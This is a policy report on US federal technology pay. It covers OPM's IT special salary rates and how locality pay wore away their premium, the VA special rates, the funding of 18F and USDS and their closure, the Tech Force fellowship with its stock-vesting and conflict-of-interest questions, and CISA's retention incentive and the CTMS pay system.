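In January 2001 OPM gave about 33,000 federal IT staff special salary rates, the higher pay tables it can set for a named occupation. The IRS lost its outside experts because Congress let a law expire, but nobody repealed these special rates. Their premium shrank because locality pay kept rising, until the ordinary salary for many of these jobs was higher than the special one.

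### Raises for junior staff in 2001

The new rates covered computer specialists, computer engineers and computer scientists in grades GS-5, 7, 9, 11 and 12. In *Special Salary Rates for IT Workers*, a memo from OPM to agencies, Romero (2000) predicted that most of them would get raises of about 7 to 33 percent, including that year's annual raise. The lowest grades gained the most. Agencies had to pay the new rates.

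OPM concentrated on junior staff because agencies had the most trouble hiring them and government pay lagged furthest behind private pay at that level. Turnover was as high as 30 percent a year in the lower IT grades but below 3 percent in the higher ones, according to Route Fifty (2001). More than half of federal IT workers would also become eligible to retire within about five years, and agencies needed people to replace them.

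Government Executive's *Higher grade IT workers feel cheated by new pay scale* (2000) reported that staff at GS-13 and above got nothing from the new pay tables and resented it. In Washington, a GS-12 at step 10 now earned $72,089, slightly more than a GS-13 at step 5. OPM replied that pay ranges normally overlap and that it had not found the same staffing problems at higher grades across the government. It suggested that agencies use retention allowances for senior staff they needed to keep.

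### How locality pay caught up

OPM sets each IT rate by adding a fixed percentage to base pay. OPM's *2003 Special Salary Rate Table Number 999C* (2003), which covers Washington and ten other areas, lists supplements of 40 percent at GS-5, 35 percent at GS-7, 30 percent at GS-9, 20 percent at GS-11 and 15 percent at GS-12. An employee gets either this supplement or locality pay, whichever is higher, so the premium for a GS-9 is:

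premium = 1.30 ÷ (1 + locality percentage) − 1

The table shows pay for a GS-9 employee at step 1 in Washington. In 2001 this employee earned $43,230 under OPM's *Special Salary Rate Table Number 999C* (2001), instead of $36,656 under OPM's *Salary Table 2001-DCB* (2001). Some later figures are calculated from base pay and the published percentages, and those for 2011 and 2020 assume the supplement was still 30 percent.

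| Year | Locality percentage | Ordinary salary | IT special rate | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10.23% | $36,656 | $43,230 | $6,574 (17.9%) |
| 2003 | 12.74% | $40,044 | $46,175 | $6,131 (15.3%) |
| 2011 | 24.22% | $51,630 | $54,032 | $2,402 (4.7%) |
| 2019 | 29.32% | $57,510 | $57,812 | $302 (0.5%) |
| 2020 | 30.48% | $59,534 | $59,315 | None |

Between 2001 and 2019 the special rate rose by 34 percent and the ordinary salary by 57 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 44 percent, so a new GS-9 employee on the special rate could buy less in 2019 than in 2001. Once the ordinary salary was slightly higher than the special rate, employees moved to it, so nobody took a pay cut.

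The premium disappeared sooner in the higher grades, where it had been smaller. In 2001, the special rate gave a GS-12 at step 1 in Washington only $2,300 more. Government Executive's *Not-so-special pay* (2002) projected that ordinary pay for a GS-12 in Los Angeles would probably overtake the special rate by 2005. GS-12 no longer appeared in OPM's *Special Salary Rate Table Number 999B* (2008), which covered areas with low locality percentages. By 2011, Washington's locality percentage had also passed the 20 percent supplement for GS-11.

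OPM's *Special Rate Table Number 999C* (2019) still used the 2003 supplements for the four remaining grades. If the supplements have not changed since, a GS-7 employee in Washington gets a premium of 0.8 percent in 2026, or less than $500 a year, and a GS-5 employee gets 4.5 percent.

### Why OPM let the premium shrink

OPM reviews special rates every year and could have raised the supplements. But according to Government Executive's *OPM begins annual process of adjusting special pay rates* (2004), special rates are "designed to erode in value" until the staff who receive them can return to the General Schedule (GS). Special-rate employees got an average raise of 2.7 percent in 2004, compared with 4.1 percent for the average GS worker.

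If a shortage is temporary, this method can let the premium fade without anyone losing pay. However, locality pay follows wages for all kinds of work in an area, so it can eliminate a premium for programmers while they are still scarce. OPM had been harsher from 1982 to 1988, when it gave some special-rate employees no raises. The National Treasury Employees Union sued, and a court ruled that these employees must get at least the annual GS increase. The government began providing back pay only in 2003.

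OPM also lacked good evidence on whether the IT rates were working. In January 2003 it announced a study of their effect on hiring and retention (Randa, 2003, *Information Technology (IT) Special Salary Rates Study*). Almost two years later, OPM's director was still asking for data on the recruitment, retention and pay of IT staff. In *Special Rates for Information Technology Employee* (James, 2004), she told agencies that the "only viable option" for 2005 was to raise the IT rates by the same percentage as base pay. Wherever locality pay went up, the IT rates' advantage over ordinary pay would therefore shrink again.

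In May 2005 OPM ended 103 special rate tables and revised 217 others, covering many occupations, according to *Changes in Special Rate Schedules* (Blair, 2005). The rates it removed no longer raised anyone's pay because locality pay was already higher, so no employee lost money.

### New rates at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for military veterans, tried higher pay tables for IT staff again in 2023. The PACT Act of 2022 had extended care and benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, and VA was modernizing the computer systems that handle their claims. The act also gave VA pay powers that other departments lacked. In January OPM approved special rates for much the same IT occupations as in 2001, and VA began paying them on July 16.

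VA expected the rates to cover more than 7,000 people, according to Federal News Network. The average raise was 17 percent, or about $18,000, according to Federal Times' *IT workers at VA get 17% pay boost* (2023). At those figures, the raises would cost at least $126 million a year, not counting any increase in pension contributions and other benefits.

Unlike the 2001 rates, the new ones were meant to help senior staff too, but a pay cap of $183,500 left little room to raise their salaries. Federal News Network's *OMB tells agencies to target the use of special salary rate* (2023) describes draft tables for Washington that raised the starting salary for a GS-5 from $42,870 to $54,360, or almost 27 percent. The salary for a GS-15 at step 1 would rise from $155,700 to $161,000, or 3.4 percent.

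Federal News Network reported that VA estimated its pay gap with industry at 66 percent. If that means private employers paid 66 percent more than VA, the average VA raise narrowed the gap to about 42 percent.

VA struggled to hire IT staff before the raise, and its IT office hired more people afterward, according to Federal News Network's *Special salary rate gives VHA ‘more robust,’ longer-term tools*. This is weak evidence that the higher pay worked, because large technology companies had recently laid off tens of thousands of people, which would have made recruiting easier for any government office.

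The effect on attrition is even less clear, and it would have to be large to justify the cost on its own. Each percentage point off the annual attrition rate would keep about 70 people, so if the rate fell by five points, the higher pay would cost about $360,000 for each extra person kept. Like the SEC calculation, this one leaves out the value of attracting better recruits.

The raise also encouraged VA to increase pay for other staff. Its health service later approved special rates, worth about 15 percent, for the human resources employees it needed to recruit doctors and nurses.

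### Why other agencies did not follow

VA had originally planned to raise IT pay together with other agencies. In the fall of 2022, it and several others, including the State, Energy and Health departments, asked OPM for higher rates that could apply across the government. About 100,000 IT employees would have received higher pay. At VA's average raise of $18,000, that would have cost about $1.8 billion a year, though the average at other agencies might have been different.

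Agencies would have had to pay for the raises themselves, and during the 2023 negotiations over the federal debt limit they were already preparing for possible budget cuts. The White House budget office later told them that it would provide no new money and that they should limit the higher rates to the jobs, grades or places with the worst shortages. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Ann Dunkin, told a conference that the budget office doubted the rates were necessary and thought agencies could not afford them, and that the plan was "gone", according to MeriTalk (2023). In 2001, by contrast, OPM had made its rates compulsory.

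The Defense Department objected instead to how few job classifications the rates covered. The Air Force's chief information officer, Venice Goodwine, oversaw 31 IT and cyber specialties, and she said that by GS-14 or GS-15, many of her staff were in management classifications that the rates did not cover. Raising pay for only some of them would have created new inequities, so the Air Force used a separate pay system for its cyber staff. OPM (2024) later drafted a law for a new cyber pay system that would tie raises to performance and capabilities, but Congress would have to pass it.

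### Agencies bidding against one another

One aim of the original plan was to make IT pay more uniform across agencies. Kiran Ahuja, then OPM's director, had said that agencies were competing with one another as well as with private firms for cyber staff, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Federal Agencies Recommend Increased Pay for Government IT Personnel*. Because only VA paid the new rates, the plan made pay less uniform. VA advertised the raise to job seekers as a benefit that no other civilian agency could match.

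The draft tables suggest that a GS-5 in Washington could earn about $11,500 more at VA than in the same grade at Energy, without giving up a federal pension or moving house. Nobody appears to have counted how many people left other agencies for VA, but the number matters for judging the policy. If higher pay lets VA hire 300 more specialists and 100 of them come from other agencies, the government as a whole gains only 200, and the other agencies have 100 vacancies to fill at lower salaries.

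Departments competing for IT staff have no pay comparability rule like the one for financial regulators. A well-funded agency, or one with its own pay law, can therefore raise salaries without considering the effect on the rest of the government.

### Staff cuts and the 2027 expiry date

The VA rates appear to have survived the budget and staffing cuts of 2025 and 2026. Kupor (2025) announced in *2025 Annual Review of Special Rates (Results)* that OPM would not end or reduce any special rate tables in January 2026 and would raise all of them by 1 percent. Locality percentages stayed the same, so none of the premiums shrank relative to ordinary pay. The president told the House speaker that the pay freeze planned for 2027 would not hurt recruitment or retention (Wagner, 2026, *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers*). The freeze would preserve the VA premium over the General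 Schedule, but the gap with private-sector pay would widen if private employers kept raising salaries.

VA kept the higher rates but still lost tens of thousands of employees across the department. Katz (2026), in *VA has shed 40,000 employees, Democratic report finds*, gives totals of both 40,000 and 30,000, possibly because one counts departures and the other subtracts new hires. Thousands of those who left were frontline health workers. It is unclear how many worked in IT, so these totals can't show whether the higher salaries helped VA keep IT staff.

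The rates are due to end in September 2027, according to Federal News Network. If they expire, current staff might keep their salaries and receive smaller raises for some years, as many former NSPS employees did. Recruits would start on the ordinary scale immediately, so VA would lose its hiring advantage well before its payroll costs fell.

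## Digital service units in Washington: USDS, 18F and the Tech Force

The US Digital Service (USDS) and 18F, both created in 2014, recruited hundreds of technologists without a special salary table like the one VA used. They placed recruits near the top of the General Schedule (GS), hired them quickly for short terms, and offered them work on public services that millions of people relied on. Within six weeks of taking office in January 2025, the new administration had repurposed USDS and closed 18F. In December 2025 it announced a much larger program, the Tech Force, also built on short appointments.

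### High grades, short terms and a mission

Both units grew out of frustration with government software, which became a national embarrassment when HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, failed at its launch in October 2013. A small group of engineers, several of them from technology companies, helped repair it. In August 2014 the White House set up USDS inside its budget office to send similar teams to other troubled projects. It chose Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer who had worked on the repair, to lead the unit. USDS grew to about 200 people.

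The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods, office space and technology for other agencies, had launched 18F five months earlier and named it after its address at 1800 F Street. 18F built websites and software for agencies and taught them to buy better technology from contractors. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016), 18F grew from 33 people in April 2014 to 201 in March 2016.

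Neither unit could pay more than the GS cap. 18F made its offers competitive by classifying most of its jobs at the highest grades. In March 2016, 119 of its 201 staff were at GS-15 and another 41 were at GS-14. It had hired 27 of them directly at GS-15, step 10, which then paid $160,300 and normally takes 18 years to reach from step 1. 18F could therefore pay a premium through grade and step without a law authorizing it.

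Fast hiring also mattered, so 18F used excepted-service hiring powers, mainly Schedule A(r), which covers fellowship programs, and another for digital experts. These appointments lasted two years, and 18F could extend them once, to a maximum of four. About 93 percent of its staff, or 187 people, were on fixed terms. 18F would have to replace about 47 of them a year if everyone stayed four years, and about 94 if everyone left after two. USDS also recruited for tours of up to four years. Neither unit seems to have published regular attrition figures, and an ordinary attrition rate would be hard to interpret because both units, like DARPA, planned for people to leave.

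The mission had to make up for the rest of the pay gap. Suppose an engineer earning $280,000 at a technology company accepts $160,000 to improve the system that processes veterans' benefits. The work, together with federal benefits and the experience, must be worth at least $120,000 a year to her. This is cheap for the government, but if her superiors assign her to work she doesn't believe in, the change is like a pay cut of up to $120,000.

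Not every recruit took a pay cut. GSA later placed 18F in a division called Technology Transformation Services (TTS), and its inspector general reviewed 64 cases from 2021 to 2024 in which TTS had started a recruit above step 1. More than 70 percent of those recruits earned more than they had in the private sector, and one went from $100,000 to $157,428 (GSA Office of Inspector General, *GSA’s Technology Transformation Services Violated Hiring Rules and Overpaid Incentives*, 2025). The sample leaves out everyone who started at step 1 and isn't limited to 18F, so it can't show how common pay cuts were. But it suggests that the top of the normal scale is already attractive to many competent technologists, even if it is far below what the largest AI companies pay.

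### White House money and client fees

USDS relied on appropriations to the White House for overseeing government technology, and on occasional larger sums. The largest was $200 million from the pandemic relief law of March 2021, which USDS could commit until the end of September 2024, an average of about $57 million a year. Because client agencies did not have to cover the whole cost, USDS could work where a failure would do the most harm, including at agencies with little money to spare. But when one-off funds expire, an office that has used them to expand must find another way to pay its staff or let their terms run out.

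GSA paid for 18F from the Acquisition Services Fund, a revolving fund that sells goods and services to other agencies and is supposed to recover what it spends. GSA's leaders chose the fund, which had a balance of $1.29 billion in February 2016, because it could sustain 18F from one administration to the next. In return, 18F had to charge its clients enough to cover its direct costs and overheads. The GSA Office of Inspector General found that 18F did not come close to doing so in its first years.

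| Fiscal year | Revenue 18F projected | Revenue it received | Spending | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.8 million | $0 | $8.7 million | $8.7 million |
| 2015 | $32.6 million | $22.3 million | $31.8 million | $9.5 million |
| 2016 | $84.2 million (full year) | $27.8 million (nine months) | $41.3 million (nine months) | $13.5 million (nine months) |

18F's losses added up to $31.66 million by the end of June 2016. It had done $1.49 million of work in 2014 but did not collect the money until the following year. Its managers first aimed to break even in fiscal 2019, then moved the date to 2020.

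High pay grades made it harder for 18F to break even. In fiscal 2016, it charged clients $205 an hour for a GS-15. Its staff spent 48 percent of their recorded time on work for paying clients and the rest on internal projects, training, meetings and leave. A GS-15 who billed 48 percent of a 2,080-hour working year would bring in about $205,000. At step 10, that person's salary was $160,300. If benefits added another 30 percent, the total cost would be about $208,000, so 18F would lose money on them even before paying for recruiters, accountants or an office. If the same person billed 70 percent of their time, they would bring in nearly $300,000.

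18F could have charged more, but it kept its rates low to avoid discouraging clients. Until July 2016 its handbook also described some of the work that no client paid for as "the cultural lifeblood of 18F". The inspector general's examples included 727 hours on branding, including a new logo. The branding attracted press attention but accounted for only about $140,000. Promotional work, such as blog posts and talks, took almost 14,000 hours, worth an estimated $2.3 million. Some of this probably helped recruitment, which is a real cost for a unit that has to replace its staff every few years.

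18F was also careless about getting paid. In 101 of its 202 agreements, the period of work began before both sides had signed, and staff had already logged billable hours on 50 of those projects. An 18F manager explained that agreements took 35 to 65 days to complete and clients often needed help immediately. The delay was an obstacle, but 18F risked not being able to collect payment when it started early.

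18F still depended on its parent agency, GSA, even though it charged fees. GSA offices were its largest customer, with agreements worth $23.75 million over three years, followed by the Department of Homeland Security with $15.38 million. Together they accounted for more than half of the total.

GSA's leaders defended the losses as an investment they expected to recover later, and pointed out that many other programs financed by the fund were also losing money. Thomas Sharpe, the official responsible for the fund, advised them at least three times to pause hiring, but they refused because demand was strong. Sharpe later complained of reprisals, and the GSA Office of Inspector General investigated both that complaint and his claims about the program. In response to allegations that the whole arrangement was illegal, GSA concluded that it could properly use the fund for TTS, but that the division's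 leaders had committed gross mismanagement and broken the law on work for other agencies.

TTS did $131 million of business in 2023, up from $96 million two years earlier but well below its target of $157 million, according to Government Executive (2023). GSA was still projecting a loss of about $29 million for the division. Its director, Ann Lewis, argued that judging TTS only by whether it recovered its costs ignored the value of tools that other agencies could reuse. That is a fair argument for public funding, but it is difficult to make for a unit that is supposed to support itself through fees.

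### Hiring rules and the price of speed

The GSA Office of Inspector General's second major review, published in July 2025, covered hiring across TTS in the three years to March 2024. Of the 32 hiring actions it sampled, 21 used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip competitive ranking and the preference that veterans normally receive. An agency may use this authority only for a critical need or a severe shortage of candidates, and is then supposed to take any qualified applicant. The review found that TTS instead used it to search for the best applicants. Veterans made up 9 percent of TTS staff, compared with 26 percent of GSA staff.

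This is a serious limitation for a technical unit. TTS wanted to hire quickly and compare candidates carefully, but the law let it do only one or the other. Some of its other practices are harder to excuse. It closed some job announcements after a single day, and its managers appeared to have picked certain people for promotion before advertising the posts.

The auditors also criticized payments to the US Digital Corps, a two-year program for early-career technologists. All 82 fellows hired in 2022 and 2023 got recruitment incentives worth 25 percent of their starting salary for each of the two years. A fellow who started on $61,947 received about $31,000 over the two years. GSA's guideline for entry-level IT jobs was 10 percent. TTS also paid more than $1 million to the 2023 group without the required annual review. The auditors considered the payments wasteful because the program had thousands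 of applicants. But the incentive may have been one reason so many people applied, or why the best of them accepted. To find out, TTS would have had to offer some recruits less, as the Mexican government did in its hiring experiment.

Across TTS, 52 percent of staff were at GS-15, compared with 14 percent in another GSA technology office of similar size. The auditors saw this as a threat to equal pay for work of equal value. The head of GSA's acquisition service, which includes both offices, replied that the two did significantly different work. He had a point, since TTS staff built and repaired systems while the other office mostly connected agencies with suppliers. But giving most employees the top grade left them no higher grade to reach on the ordinary scale, and colleagues elsewhere in GSA might understandably object.

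### The takeover of USDS and the end of 18F

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order renaming USDS the US DOGE Service and making it the base for his cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). USDS already had a budget, fast hiring powers and working relationships with technology staff across the government, so the new team did not have to wait for Congress to create an office. The order also set up a temporary organization within the renamed service, due to end on July 4, 2026.

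In mid-February the administration dismissed about 40 of the original USDS staff. On February 25, another 21 resigned in a joint letter, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services. Their pay scale had not changed since January. Some may have expected to lose their jobs anyway, but the letter is unusually direct evidence that an office that relies on its mission to keep people can lose them when it changes that mission.

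GSA closed 18F on March 1. The agency's leaders called the unit non-critical and dismissed its staff, by then fewer than 100 people. Almost four weeks earlier, Elon Musk, who was leading DOGE's work, had posted on his social network that the group had been "deleted".

High pay does not explain these decisions. Both units paid within the normal scale, and the administration soon offered similar salaries to a new set of technologists. Funding does not explain them well either. 18F's early losses gave its opponents an argument, but GSA kept expanding TTS for years after the inspector general exposed them, and the division still had 688 employees in February 2025. USDS, which had a different source of money, lost its independence first. The highly critical audit of TTS hiring came out four months after 18F closed, and in the reply to it an official appointed by the same administration defended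 the effort to hire highly qualified technologists.

The outcome was political, but the units' weak legal status made it quick. Congress had not created either unit. The White House had set up USDS and could reorganize it by order, and a GSA administrator had set up 18F, so a later administrator could abolish it. Most of their staff were on fixed terms in the excepted service, where new employees generally have little right to appeal a dismissal. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, opponents of the cuts could cite duties written into law, and judges kept many of the jobs in place. A statute would probably have slowed the takeover of USDS and given staff grounds to challenge it in court, though it would not have forced the administration to use the unit well.

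The US Digital Corps outlasted 18F, although it was in the same division and auditors had condemned its incentives. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) quotes Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, telling the graduates in July 2026 that the government had "starved for talent". Since their program survived, the administration probably did not object to short technical appointments or bonuses in themselves.

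### How the Tech Force works

OPM launched the US Tech Force on December 15, 2025, to recruit about 1,000 people for two-year terms. Most would be early-career engineers, data specialists and product managers, with experienced managers on loan from technology companies. Kupor himself came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. OPM's launch announcement lists 29 partner companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. The companies can offer training and mentors, nominate their own employees, and recruit fellows who finish their terms. In *Making Government Cool Again*, its pitch to applicants, OPM promises a recruiting fair with these companies at the end of the two years.

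*You can make up to $200K working in Trump's new 'Tech Force'* (Smith, 2025) reported that the Tech Force required neither a degree nor a minimum amount of work experience. The top salary of $200,000 is close to the General Schedule (GS) cap of $197,200, but few fellows can expect that much. The usual grade is GS-14, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026). In Washington, that grade pays from $143,913 at step 1 to a maximum of $187,093.

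Even the minimum is high for someone with little experience. It is $22,000 more than a GS-13 in Washington earns at step 1, and some GS-13 specialists will have spent a decade learning the systems that the fellows are meant to modernize. Nobody appears to have surveyed these colleagues. The study of California university staff suggests that those on the same team as a fellow would mind the difference in pay most.

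Agencies appoint Tech Force fellows under Schedule A(r), the fellowship authority that 18F used, with the same time limits. The Department of Commerce tells its offices to state in each appointment that the fellow has no right to a later federal job. Unlike 18F, the Tech Force applies veterans' preference.

The Tech Force is funded differently from both earlier units. Agencies hire the fellows directly and pay them from their own budgets, and the program had no dedicated appropriation at its launch, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains in *US Tech Force*. A full group of 1,000 on the minimum Washington salary would cost about $144 million a year before benefits. Because agencies share the cost, the program, unlike 18F, does not need to find clients, and it is protected from a single cut by appropriators. But an agency that is short of money can decline to hire. LawAI points to the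 Presidential Management Fellows, an older program in which OPM also selected candidates and left hiring to agencies. In the ten years before the administration ended that program in 2025, on average half of its finalists did not get a federal job.

### Company stock and conflicts of interest

Technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which are shares that vest in stages while the employee stays with the company. An engineer who resigns to work for the government usually loses any unvested shares. One who takes unpaid leave might keep them, but a criminal law, section 209 of the federal ethics code, bars outside pay for government work. OPM called this an "existential challenge" to recruiting from industry.

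The Justice Department's lawyers largely removed the obstacle in March 2026. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a fellow on leave may generally keep receiving shares the company awarded earlier under its standard pay practices. The office reasoned that such shares reward past work and encourage the employee to return, so they are not payment for government service. It advised companies to complete any discretionary awards before nominating someone, and warned that giving people on government leave better benefits than others on comparable leave could break the law. The office was considering a large public company with a standard pay plan, so agencies still need to examine individual cases.

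The sums can be large. Suppose an engineer has $240,000 in shares that vest in equal quarterly installments over three years. During two years in government, she would receive shares originally worth $160,000, or $80,000 a year. With a salary of $143,913, she would receive almost $224,000 a year, more than the GS cap allows. In effect, her employer preserves part of her market pay while the agency pays her an ordinary salary.

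The drawback is that she has a personal interest in the company's share price and expects to return there. A separate law, section 208, bars her from working on matters that would directly and predictably affect her finances or her employer's. The Justice Department's lawyers assumed that fellows would obey this law, and their conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) notes that the program raises further concerns about conflicts of interest that the opinion did not settle.

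Recusal also limits what a fellow can do. Many of the partner companies sell to the government, and an engineer from a cloud provider would have to avoid decisions about that provider's contracts, even if her agency most needed her expertise there. For the same reason, someone who owns OpenAI shares would be a poor choice to test OpenAI's models. LawAI suggests that the Tech Force could supply people for AI evaluation, but an agency would have to choose them carefully or require them to sell their shares.

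### What it had delivered by late 2026

OPM hoped to place most of the first group by the end of March 2026, according to KTVZ, a local news outlet. Placing them took much longer. The figures for people at work come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Progress | Fellows at work |
|---|---|---|
| April | OPM begins offering candidates to agencies | n/a |
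| May | Agencies have hired about 200 | 10 |
| June | OPM has 911 vetted candidates available | about 60 |
| November | OPM says the program is "going really well" | about 500 |

In June, OPM had more qualified candidates than agencies were hiring. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) urged agencies not to open their own searches when a suitable pool already existed, and listed funding, security checks and interviewer availability among the possible causes of delay. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, told a panel that onboarding took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. TTS had avoided the same rule by misusing direct-hire authority. GSA temporarily put Waterman on leave after the post.

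OPM nevertheless kept widening the program. It added a NASA branch in March, and the Pentagon began its own "War Force" within the program in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). In its *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, OPM also told agencies to identify the technology posts they planned to fill through the program.

Supporters see the Tech Force as a way around slow hiring and an aging workforce. LawAI notes that only 7 percent of federal employees are under 30. The Lexington Institute's *What’s Key to Know About the U.S. Government’s Tech Force* says the fellows could spur improvements in both permanent technical staff and old systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* also sees considerable promise in assessing candidates once for many agencies. The program's size gives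 this case some support, since 500 people is more than twice the size of 18F in 2016 and twice the roughly 250 people hired over a year in the previous administration's AI hiring drive.

Critics point out that the government created part of the shortage itself. More than 300,000 federal employees had left in 2025 by the time Tech Force began, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). DOGE's dismissals probably made it harder to attract and keep technologists, as Built In's *The Government Is Offering $200K Tech Jobs* argues. The IRS alone plans for about 1,400 fewer IT staff in fiscal 2027 than it had in 2025, a reduction almost three times the number of fellows at work in November. Many of those who left knew the old systems, and a new engineer on a two-year term has little time to learn them. OPM has so far reported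 how many people it has placed, but that number is little help in judging whether they have improved anything.

It is also unclear how many fellows will stay. Kupor wants technical talent to be "resident in government long term", but expects many fellows to leave for private companies after two years, according to an interview summary from OPM. LawAI proposes letting those who finish apply for permanent posts without competing against the public, which the president could allow by executive order. A House bill introduced by James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, would also give fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, according to *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). Without such a change, a fellow who started in November 2026 will reach the two-year limit in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. The next administration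 could then let the remaining terms expire without having to close the program.

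## Cyber pay at the Department of Homeland Security

Tech Force fellows earn ordinary General Schedule (GS) salaries, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has had two ways of paying cyber specialists more. In 2015 it introduced a retention incentive at the office that later became the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps operators of essential services, such as power and water, protect theirs. In 2021 DHS launched the Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS), a separate pay system for cyber staff across the department. CISA now describes the incentive as a stopgap until CTMS was ready, but both ran for more than four years. When CISA decided to end the incentive, recipients could not transfer directly into CTMS.

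### A retention incentive for almost half the agency

The incentive was for employees who might leave for better-paid private jobs. CISA paid it at two rates, which matched OPM's normal limits for groups and individuals. According to MeriTalk, some employees qualified for 10 percent of salary as a group because of their duties. Others received 20 to 25 percent as individuals with unique skills, depending on how well their professional certifications matched a CISA-approved list.

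A list of certifications is easy to administer and to explain to colleagues. It identifies people whom private employers might want, but not which of them are thinking of leaving. An employee can also take an exam to qualify for the money.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA at Risk After OIG Accuses it of Wasting Federal Funds*, over 40 percent of CISA's staff received the incentive, at $21,000 to $25,000 a year each. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that the share was more than 70 percent in the Cybersecurity Division. CISA paid out more than $138 million between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, or about $28 million a year, enough to pay about 1,200 people $23,000 each.

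The size of the payments suggests that most recipients were on the higher rate. Even in 2026, 10 percent of the maximum GS salary is $19,720, so nobody on the group rate could have received $21,000. CISA was apparently giving a large part of its workforce the rate it had set for people with unusual skills. Some recipients would have stayed anyway, which raised the cost of each extra person kept.

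### What the auditors found

In 2023 someone told the DHS inspector general's hotline that CISA officials were knowingly approving the incentive for ineligible employees. Auditors tried to find out who had received the money and whether their jobs qualified. They could not fully account for the $138 million because CISA's human resources office had kept no records of recipients and their payments, according to Smalley's *DHS inspector general*. The auditors published their findings in September 2025.

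| People the auditors identified | Number |
|---|---|
| Staff in jobs that, according to senior CISA staff, needed no unique qualifications | 132 |
| Other staff in support offices, in roles not directly related to cybersecurity | 240 |
| Staff who received back pay that the rules did not allow, $1.41 million in total | 348 |
| Human resources officials who helped oversee approvals and also received the incentive | 2 |

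The 240 support staff worked in offices including those for strategy, external affairs and workforce engagement. FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program* reports that the auditors could not determine why these positions were critical to CISA's mission, or find evidence that people with the necessary skills were scarce.

These figures don't support MeriTalk's claim that most of the money had not gone to the right people. The first two groups add up to 372 people. If about 1,200 people received the incentive in a typical year, and all 372 were paid at the same time, they made up less than a third of recipients. The back pay averaged about $4,000 a person and came to about 1 percent of total spending. The real share of misdirected money could be higher, since the auditors could count only the cases they identified.

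The missing records matter more than the back pay because CISA needed them to find out whether the incentive worked. Without a reliable list of recipients, it could not compare how long they and similar colleagues stayed, so after ten years it could not show that the payments had persuaded anyone to stay.

The auditors blamed CISA for widening eligibility without writing detailed procedures or managing the program centrally, and DHS for providing little oversight. They argued that paying so many people risked driving away the specialists CISA most needed to keep. This is plausible, given how California university employees reacted to learning what their colleagues earned, but press accounts of the audit give no departure figures to support it.

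CISA accepted all eight recommendations. They included limiting the incentive to qualified people, setting a minimum time recipients must spend on qualifying work, tracking payments in a way auditors could check, and moving the program to a different office. The auditors also wanted CISA to consider recovering improper payments from employees, many of whom may not have known they were ineligible.

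### What staff said in reply

CISA employees who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive disagreed about the audit. Some said it lacked context because people in nontechnical jobs may still need technical knowledge. One said that a strategy is unlikely to be good if its writer doesn't understand the underlying problems, and that someone who warns the public about ransomware has to know how criminals use it and how to detect it. Another said that people "not associated with cyber" had abused the program, and a third called the report "fairly on point".

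The first objection shows that job titles are a poor way to choose recipients. A policy adviser who understands ransomware may have good offers from private companies, and CISA might struggle to replace that person. But to justify the extra pay, CISA would also have needed evidence that such people were leaving or were hard to recruit, and the auditors found none for the support offices.

Other agencies, like CISA, had trouble deciding who counted as a cyber employee. GAO found that 17 of 23 agencies had no standardized procedure for identifying them. Such vague definitions do more harm when pay depends on them, as it did at CISA, where counting as a cyber employee could be worth $25,000 a year.

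Several employees said the incentive was a big reason they were still at CISA. They feared the administration would use the audit as an excuse to abolish the incentive, and one suspected the aim was to cut pay so that people would leave.

### A pay system built around the person

On December 18, 2014, the year before the incentive began, Congress authorized what became CTMS. The law let the secretary of homeland security create a personnel system for cyber staff that was exempt from most of the usual rules on hiring, job classification and pay. The department published its regulation, *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), in August 2021, and it took effect that November, almost seven years after the law. By the end of fiscal 2021, DHS had received about $62 million to design and set up the system.

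CTMS bases pay mainly on a person's skills, whereas the GS ties it to the job. DHS first identifies the skills its cyber work requires. According to DHS's *Resources* page for applicants, they then take tests online and at an assessment center, where some tests simulate work situations, and answer interview questions about realistic scenarios. Many other federal applications ask candidates to rate their own abilities in a questionnaire. DHS assigns successful applicants to a work level, sets their salary with reference to what other employers pay, and matches them to an assignment.

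CTMS has no automatic raises, and neither time in the job nor earlier federal service counts toward pay. DHS bases raises and bonuses mainly on "mission impact", its judgment of how much an employee's skills have contributed to its cyber work. This makes CTMS similar to the pay bands at China Lake, though its limits are much higher. In 2021 the normal maximum was the vice president's official salary, $255,800, according to FedScoop. For exceptional people, the secretary could approve up to $332,100, under the same formula that limits pay for DARPA's five highest-paid experts.

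Most recruits start on much less. The first salary column below comes from DHS's *Career Tracks* and shows typical starting pay in most of the country in 2025. The second adds the 10 percent supplement that DHS pays in the Washington area.

| Career track | Experience required | Typical starting salary | With Washington supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0–2 years | $67,900–$82,500 | $74,690–$90,750 |
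| Developmental | 3 years or more | $82,800–$108,000 | $91,080–$118,800 |
| Technical | 5 years or more | $106,700–$214,500 | $117,370–$235,950 |
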